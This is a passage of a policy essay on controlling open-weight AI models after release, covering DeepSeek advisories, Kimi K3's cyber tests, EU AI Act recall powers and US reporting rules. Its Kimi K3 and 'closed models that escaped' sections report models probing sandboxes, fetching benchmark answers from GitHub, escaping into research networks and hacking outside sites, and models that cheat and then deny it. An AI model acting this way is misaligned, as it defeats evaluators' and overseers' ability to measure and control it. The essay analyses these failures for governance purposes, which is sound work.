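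The US government faces the same gap. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party tools built on them. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* attributes the order mainly to fears about data reaching China. Until the products are gone, the department encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Monitoring could reveal an app that sends data to DeepSeek's servers, but it would be much less useful for finding a contractor's tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

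### Whether later versions fixed the faults

DeepSeek's later models were better at coding than R1, so a company using R1 to write code had a good reason to upgrade even if it had seen no advisory and had never heard of CrowdStrike's finding. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in published software, CAISI measured scores of 25% for R1, 45% for R1-0528 and 55% for V3.1. CAISI (2026) later measured 74% for V4 Pro.

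But the faults did not steadily decrease as the models became more capable. R1-0528 was more resistant to hijacking than the original R1, but it was also the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 and better at software tasks, but easier to hijack, so a deployer that upgraded to it for security could have ended up with a less secure model.

CAISI has not published a comparison that shows whether V4 Pro is better than V3.1. Its April 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered capabilities and cost, but not hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, compares the security of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, with that of DeepSeek V4 and other models. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably more robust than the other open-weight models, including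 V4. V4's results can't be compared with V3.1's, because CAISI used a different set of attacks in 2025.

The evidence on jailbreaking is clearer, and it is discouraging. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a publicly shared jailbreak for V3.2 still worked unchanged on V4 Pro. The tests used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter without altering the weights. This is a misuse problem, but it shows that a developer may leave a publicly known weakness in its next model, even on servers it controls.

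CrowdStrike published its insecure-code results after R1-0528 and V3.1 had come out, but reported them only for the original R1 and the smaller derivative. Anyone can download the later models and run the same kind of test. Until someone does, R1 users who followed a notice to upgrade would take on the expense of switching for an improvement that nobody has demonstrated.

DeepSeek's own test results might not reassure deployers. In its tests, V4 Pro was roughly level with models that American companies had released about two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, which included some that developers had never seen, it was about eight months behind. The same gap could arise with safety tests, so a deployer would have good reason to want an outsider's results before trusting a fix.

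### How long old versions stay in use

Download counts can show how quickly a model spreads, but not when people stop using it. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A downloaded copy may serve thousands of customers for years or sit unused on a researcher's disk. People were still downloading WizardLM-2 thousands of times a month two years after Microsoft withdrew it, which suggests that some old models stay in use for a long time.

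Hosts' records are more informative because they count requests to a running model. Uren cites OpenRouter figures showing that 60% of the tokens requested from America in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out companies that run the weights only on their own machines, and those companies are also the hardest to reach with an advisory.

A better model doesn't always attract users quickly, either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, according to CAISI. But it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own first month. Kimi K2 Thinking came from a different company and was only a modest improvement on V3.1, so a direct successor to R1 might have attracted users faster.

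In the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined what it would take to remove Chinese models altogether. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their November 2026 report as warning that, once the models were established, removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees base that warning on the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese firms whose cheap network hardware American phone companies had installed. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen estimate that replacing the derivatives of an AI model can take "months of work", and add that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment.

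The two estimates are compatible. A company that knows it is running R1 might replace it in a few months, but the economy as a whole could take years because many companies would first have to discover that they were running it. The chairmen want American companies to stop using Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulty. They also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product, which would help with advisories about any country's models. With such lists, Cursor's customers could have checked whether a warning about Kimi applied to them.

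### Why ordinary deployers would want the fix

How far an advisory gets depends on who hears it, who wants to act on it and who can. Suppose that a share *h* of deployers hear about a fault, a share *w* of those want to get rid of it, and a share *a* of those are able to. The share that switches is

*u* = *h* × *w* × *a*.

In a made-up example, if 60% of deployers hear about an advisory, 80% of those want the fix, and half of those can apply it, 24% of all deployers switch to the later version. Even with fairly optimistic numbers, most of the faulty copies would keep running.

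For misuse, *w* is close to zero. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the version with the weakest safeguards and can use an advisory to find it, so better publicity can do more harm than good. According to Struppek and colleagues, their organisation, FAR.AI, reports weaknesses to developers when a patch is possible. It shares those that can't be patched with the wider community so that companies using the model can protect themselves, but misusers can read the same warnings.

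Most deployers do not want a misaligned model. A company whose coding assistant leaves the administrator's page open to strangers will itself suffer the consequences, so it has good reason to read the advisory and act on it. There may also be no attacker for the advisory to help, since the fault can occur without one. This is the strongest argument for relying on advisories when a released model turns out to be misaligned. It is weaker for hijacking, where deployers want the fix but attackers can use the advisory to target those that are slow to apply it.

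Cursor's reaction to the congressional investigation suggests that ordinary deployers respond to warnings. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". If it does, everyone using Composer will move to a new base model without doing anything. Warning a few large deployers can therefore protect many users.

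But Cursor is hardly typical. Congress had spent months asking it for documents and briefings, which put far more pressure on it than an advisory would. Its owner, SpaceX, also develops the Grok models, so Cursor had an obvious alternative. A small firm may have chosen an open-weight model because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Advice to stop using R1 is useful to that firm only if there is a successor it can afford.

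Some deployers who mean no harm will also have little interest in a fix. A firm that never writes code for Tibetans or Uyghurs may reasonably decide that CrowdStrike's finding doesn't affect it. Users gave GPT-4o's flattering responses approving ratings, so a company selling an AI companion might prefer to keep a model that flatters. The harm may also fall on someone other than the deployer. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it running for about six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh. The operator already knew about the attack, so an advisory about the model would probably have changed little.

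## Kimi K3: misbehaviour found after the weights were public

In July 2026, the British and American governments reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, would attempt cyberattacks when testers asked it to. Moonshot could still have acted on this potential for misuse for every user before it published the weights, on schedule, a few days later. In early August, the American start-up Frontier Security reported that K3 had cheated on a test by downloading the answers. This was a mild case of misalignment, but because the weights were already public, Moonshot could correct it only on its own service.

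### Eleven days on the API

Moonshot launched K3 in its apps and on its API on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Until the weights were released, K3 was a hosted model fully under Moonshot's control. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing power.

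The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot had released the weights as promised. The table shows how the release changed Moonshot's position.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose K3 Moonshot could change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 in its apps and API | Everyone's |
| 23 July | The two governments publish their assessment | Everyone's |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights | From publication, only its own customers' |
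| 5–6 August | Frontier Security reports the cheating | Only its own customers' |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches a successor, K3.1 Pro | Only its own customers' |

### What the governments tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with CAISI, the American agency that had tested DeepSeek's models, on *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two tests.

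The first, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% across 41 tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

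The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the agencies estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way into the network. Their simulated company was an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built-in route to the end.

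These scores probably understate how useful K3 was to an ordinary attacker compared with the American models. The agencies tested the American models with safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

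Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes an in-house coding test of 80 tasks, some of them related to security. A cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback. Moonshot disclosed these numbers to explain its rivals' scores. The card lists no refusals for K3 and has no section on safety.

Moonshot had four days between the assessment and its deadline. It could have kept K3 API-only while strengthening the safeguards, although people could have removed many of them by fine-tuning once the weights were out. K3 was far behind the best American models in the assessment, which was an argument for going ahead. But it was ahead of GLM-5.2, so publishing it gave everyone a better hacking model than any they could previously download.

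The agencies published nothing about whether K3 cheats, although AISI had a way to measure this. Two days before the K3 assessment, AISI announced that every model it had tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. It counted a model as cheating if the model did something forbidden or outside the task's scope to complete a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit what they had done.

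### The answers on GitHub

Frontier Security was testing K3's defensive cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model solves a security problem to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Frontier ran K3 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet so it would have to solve the problem unaided.

According to Frontier's account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), K3 probed its network connection and found that it could reach GitHub. It then downloaded the benchmark's official repository, which contained the solutions, and read the answer from the files.

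K3 could do this without bypassing the sandbox's restrictions. Agents often need to install software while they work, so the sandbox allowed connections to a few sites that distribute it, including GitHub, and blocked most other websites.

Frontier called K3's behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting a measured goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. Frontier wanted to know whether K3 could work out the flag, but the test only measured whether K3 produced the right one, so copying the answer earned the score. CAISI calls this kind of failure "solution contamination" and identifies internet access as a common cause.

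The same tendency can cause trouble outside a test. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass all its checks. The agent could fix the program, or it could delete the checks that fail, in which case the company would see no failures even though the program is still broken.

The incident fits the definition of misalignment used here, because Frontier did not want K3 to look up the answers and Moonshot presumably did not either. How serious it was depends partly on K3's instructions, which news reports do not reproduce. K3 disobeyed if Frontier had told it to work without outside help. If Frontier had instead relied on the sandbox to enforce that rule, searching GitHub was roughly what a programmer would do when stuck.

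### How much was the sandbox's fault

Frontier ran the test itself, using AISI's free software, Inspect, but several news outlets wrongly connected the British government with it. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that AISI operated the environment, and OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) repeats the mistake in its title. An early version of Bloomberg's story, published in The Straits Times as *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, included no reply from AISI, but a later version in Insurance Journal adds that AISI was not involved. The mistake is understandable because AISI had tested K3 two weeks earlier.

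An AISI spokesperson blamed Frontier's settings, calling the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and saying that users of Inspect were responsible for configuring it (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a leak but said that K3 had also chosen to exploit it.

As AISI says, better settings would have prevented the incident. The settings let K3 get the answers, but the tendency to look for them and use them came from the model, and it will matter again whenever a deployer makes a similar mistake.

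Frontier's broader claims are harder to defend. Singer argued that K3 lacked the internal guardrails of other models and told Bloomberg that this made it "a very good hacking model". Looking up a published answer takes no hacking skill, and K3 scored well behind the American models on government tests of that skill. AISI had also caught American models cheating. Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

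To show that K3 is unusually prone to cheating, researchers would have to run several models many times in the same leaky sandbox, with and without an explicit instruction not to look up the answers. News coverage of Frontier's work includes no such comparison and no figure for how often K3 looked up the answers. K3's open weights would make this experiment easier to run.

### What Moonshot said and changed

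Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Bloomberg or Reuters and does not appear to have commented on the incident since. Anzen Research, a little-known group that tested K3 in scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and murder, invited Moonshot to reply on 6 August and listed the response as pending. Nobody has reported that Moonshot has added a safeguard to K3's API or issued an advisory to people running the weights.

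Moonshot did release a successor, K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. It launched the model on its apps and API on 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were public.

This time Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity-related material from mid-training, when the model learns from a large body of text, and from reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

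That is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, since users can delete a filter but can't easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. However, it did not make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, up from 41% for K3. The model's general improvement in coding and long tasks evidently outweighed the effect of the missing data.

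China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes the strongest closed models, Moonshot can meet this aim and still release the open-weight model that is best at hacking.

The changes also can't be credited to Frontier's report. Moonshot presented them as a response to concerns about hacking, and the Chinese government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes. None of the announced changes concerns cheating. TechNode reports that Moonshot expanded reinforcement learning for coding and long-running agent tasks. This could make specification gaming worse if the training rewarded results without checking how the model got them. Nobody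 appears to have repeated Frontier's test on K3.1 Pro.

### API users and people running the weights

Moonshot could have moved its own API customers to a corrected model by replacing K3 on its servers. It could also have added a standing instruction telling K3 to stay within the limits of its environment. A filter would have been less useful, because coding agents routinely download files from GitHub. Moonshot could have seen the command on its servers, but it would not have known that GitHub was supposed to be inaccessible in this customer's test.

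None of these measures would affect downloaded copies. Anyone running one would have to install a successor or apply the precautions that Frontier recommended for test environments. Paganini summarises these as blocking network access by default and checking the commands a model ran as well as its final score. A company can do both without waiting for Moonshot, and both work with any model. They protect against this particular shortcut but would not stop an agent from deleting a failing check inside its own sandbox.

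Moonshot may have had a better chance of reaching deployers than the publisher of a small model would, because few people can run K3 at home. Its 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at about four bits each, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Most users outside Moonshot's own service probably rent K3 from a cloud host, and a host that installed a corrected version could provide it to all its customers.

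According to TechInformed, the Kimi K3 License requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot should know who its largest hosts are. It could have used those agreements to require hosts to pass on warnings or adopt corrected versions. The public terms that TechInformed describes deal with money and branding. They also exempt companies that use K3 only internally, so Moonshot would have no list of those companies.

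### The closed models that escaped

K3 was one of several models that left their test environments that summer, and the others did more harm. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software during an internal evaluation, escaped a sealed environment and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for solutions to the test (Engadget, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*).

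Other cases also began with a misconfigured test, as K3's did. OpenAI describes a test run by an outside evaluator, Irregular, in which the models were told they had no internet access when they did. The target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model attacked that site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Engadget reports that Anthropic and Meta also traced escapes to errors by Irregular, and that their models hacked outside organisations too.

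K3 only read files that were already public, and the OECD's monitor found no actual harm. That may not mean K3 is safer. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers K3 was looking for were freely available, so it had no need to break into anything. Nobody has reported what K3 does when the answers are behind a password. K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading American models, but it had completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

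The American developers also had more control over what happened next. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that their models were either unreleased or running with deliberately weakened safeguards. OpenAI could withhold an unreleased model, and on 7 August it said it was slowing the release of its Astra model. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) attributes that decision to "critical" hacking abilities that OpenAI could not control, rather than to an escape.

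Moonshot could not delay K3's release after 27 July. It could still have investigated the misbehaviour, but Frontier had the records of the test, and Moonshot would have had its own records only if Frontier had used Moonshot's API. Repairing the sandbox was up to Frontier. Moonshot could have retrained K3, as the American companies could retrain their models, but people with the old weights would have had to choose to replace them. Moonshot could also have published an advisory.

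Moonshot had another chance to delay releasing weights with K3.1 Pro. It again launched the model on its API first and announced a date for the weights, this time 12 days after the launch, which amounted to a short staged release. On 9 November, after the weights were out, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with serious attacks, but that its safeguards were easy to defeat. Outsiders had now published a fault in a Kimi model within two weeks of its weights becoming public twice in four months.

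## The EU AI Act and US rules: what an order or a report can reach

The British and American agencies that tested Kimi K3 could publish their findings but had no power to delay the release of its weights. Six days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, the European Commission gained the power to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order binds the developer, but not people who already have copies of an open-weight model. American rules mostly concern reporting, and the federal government's programme for reviewing models before release apparently excludes open-weight models.

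### The power to recall a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name, even free of charge.

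The "request" is effectively an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission recall a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a new filter, though a court might well expect more. A withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. To demand measures that reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". It can also negotiate first and make a provider's promises legally binding, which could turn an if-then commitment into a duty.

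Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal or recall so far. In late August, it began asking providers for information, including how they monitor models after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. On 11 September, after models escaped from test environments over the summer, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

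In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". The escapes involved models that OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled, so nobody has yet had to work out how to recall public weights.

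### How a publisher of weights could comply

Suppose the Commission orders a company to recall an open-weight model because it deceives its users. The company could easily restrict the model by deleting its official download page and blocking European customers from its API. To withdraw it, the company would also ask Hugging Face, Ollama and the cloud hosts to stop offering copies. Neither step would affect anyone who already had the weights.

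A recall is supposed to deal with those people, but the company has little power over them. It could write to the hosts and customers it knows, publish an advisory and offer a corrected successor. Some commercial contracts might let it insist that a customer stop using the model, but under the Apache 2.0 licence it could only ask. WizardLM-2 stayed on sale through other companies' servers for 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. A recall letter would probably have shortened that, because hosts are businesses with reputations to protect, but it would not have reached the copies on private machines.

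It is unclear whether the company would then have complied. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products, not the models inside them. Recalling a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return, removal from service or disabling. If the same definition applies to models, a company could comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies kept running. A stricter reading would require a successful recall, which no publisher of weights can deliver.

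The rule on fines favours the lenient reading, because a company that has tried everything available has not intentionally or negligently failed to comply. The Commission could reply that the company was negligent to publish the weights without any way to correct them. That argument would be hard to win against a company that had tested its model carefully, but more plausible against one that had not. If it succeeded, the recall power would mainly give companies a reason to be cautious before release.

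Authorities in the member states can act against the people using a model. If an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the Act allows authorities to order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Operators include deployers and distributors as well as providers. An authority could therefore make a clinic stop using a faulty derivative of a model, but it would first have to know that the clinic had one, and it would have to do the same for every other clinic.

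### Reporting an incident in someone else's copy

Providers of models with systemic risk must also track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An open licence exempts some providers from documentation duties, but not those whose models have systemic risk, so the developer of a very capable open-weight model has the same duty to report as OpenAI.

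A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. K3's cheating on a test would not qualify, since it only read public files. The insecure code that CrowdStrike got from R1 would not qualify until its use caused one of these harms. The reporting duty therefore misses early signs of misalignment, which other deployers would most like to hear about.

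The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. A provider that signs the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

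For public weights, reporting depends on that awareness. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must acquire it by watching the media, research papers and incident databases, and by giving deployers and members of the public a way to report problems. This could work when the press names the model, as it did with R1. It would have failed with the agent MJ Rathbun, even if the attack on Scott Shambaugh had been serious enough to report, because no published account identified the model that wrote it.

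The Code also requires a report to describe the chain of events and the root cause. A deployer running its own copy of the model has the records needed for this, so the developer would have to ask for them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

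Developers of hosted models have trouble noticing incidents too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said in November that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). But unlike most publishers of weights, developers of hosted models can search their logs once they hear of a problem.

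Deployers may be a better source of reports about open-weight models. Mätzler reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, so they can describe a fault without waiting for the developer to discover it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, will also have to report serious incidents under a separate article, which the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) explains. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so that duty will probably produce few reports before then.

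### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

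This threshold is very high. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens in the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves *N* unchanged, so the modifier would need more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that is 6 trillion. Betley's team made models broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, those come to 6 million tokens, a millionth of the threshold.

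A customer whose fine-tuned model produces text in favour of enslaving humanity is therefore very unlikely to count as the provider of that model. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a customer qualifies because a small modification greatly increased the model's risk. Even then, the customer's duties would cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Usually, only the original provider has a duty to report as a model provider, and it may not know that the fine-tuned model exists.

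Different rules apply to the original developer. Orrick notes that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power the training uses. On that reading, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, is legally the same model as K3, and releasing it would not end Moonshot's duties towards K3.

### California's reporting law and its vetoed predecessor

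California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
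- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Deception of the developer is the closest to misalignment as researchers usually discuss it, and a developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. But this part of the definition hardly applies to public weights, because a downloaded copy runs without any developer controls or monitoring to get around. It also doesn't cover a copy that deceives the company running it. Unauthorised access hardly applies either, because the developer has authorised everyone to download the weights.

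An incident in someone else's copy could still be reportable if it killed or injured people. The developer would have 15 days to report it after learning of it, probably from the news. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which would help more than the developer's duty to report if a deployer noticed the incident first.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. Open-source developers feared that early drafts would make them responsible for copies on other people's computers. Legislators narrowed the duty in the final version, where a full shutdown covered only the training of a model and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

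The amendment made the duty possible to obey, but a developer could have complied fully while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. That would have reached some copies outside the developer's control, but only those run by very large customers. Soares reports that American lawmakers are now proposing a "kill switch" for AI models, and they will have to decide whether it should apply to copies the developer doesn't control.

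### Enforcing a ban through hosts

In 2026, the US federal government began a voluntary review of AI models before their release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the programme except that it apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against possible restrictions on Chinese models.

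MacCarthy considers the exclusion illogical. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. The decision to publish them is no reason to test version 1.2 less thoroughly.

Critics often object that users can strip the safeguards from public weights in minutes, so a review would examine a safer model than the one criminals use. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. He understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can switch off a fine-tune on its servers. But the objection is mainly about misuse, and a review that caught deception before release would still protect ordinary deployers.

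MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail the review. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while "bad actors abroad" downloaded them anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach those companies.

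A ban would affect some users much more than others. Few people can run a model as large as K3 without a cloud company, so a ban enforced through hosts would stop most American use of it. The smallest WizardLM-2 runs on an ordinary computer, so a ban would do much less to stop people from using copies they had already saved. A host that sells access to a named model can remove it from its list, but one that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded.

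MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach copies and companies abroad, and hopes for an agreement with China. In one respect, this limit matters less for misalignment than for misuse, because misalignment would hurt the same American businesses that would obey a ban. But a misaligned agent running on a foreign server can attack an American website as easily as one running in the United States.

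### Reports, orders and lost control

| Rule | Information it produces | Deployments it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93 withdrawal | Little | The developer's own downloads and service |
| Article 93 recall | Perhaps a list of known deployers | Others' copies, if their holders cooperate or a contract obliges them to |
| Incident duties in the Act and Code | Reports of serious harm the developer hears about | None directly |
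| SB 53 | Reports of rare, severe incidents | None directly |
| SB 1047's shutdown duty (vetoed) | None | Copies the developer controls |
| A ban enforced through hosts (proposed) | Possibly which customers used the model | Most hosted copies within the country's jurisdiction |

A recall depends most on the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. Reporting duties require less control, but a developer can meet them only if it learns of the incident. Of the measures in the table, only a ban on hosts could stop other people's copies without the developer's help, and no American law yet provides for one on the grounds MacCarthy proposes.

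The Commission's existing power would be most useful before the weights are public, when an order to the developer still covers every copy. But the Commission would have to act quickly. Moonshot planned to offer K3.1 Pro on its API for only 12 days before publishing the weights. When Virkkunen spoke in November, the AI Office was still analysing replies to questions it had sent in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its work. Regulators could hardly evaluate a model from scratch in 12 days, so a decision to stop the release would have to rely largely on tests the developer had already run.

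## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing before the weights go out

Two American companies have described in some detail how they tested an open-weight model before releasing it: OpenAI for gpt-oss in 2025 and Thinking Machines for Inkling in 2026. The tests give a fairly good idea of what a criminal could do with each model, but much less idea of how it will behave for ordinary deployers, whose fine-tuning may change that behaviour anyway.

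### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

In July 2025, less than three months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI was about to publish its first open model in years (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). On Friday 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and could not say how much. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the company's research on the model, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later retire it (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

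After a delay of about three weeks, OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. People were downloading the larger one more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

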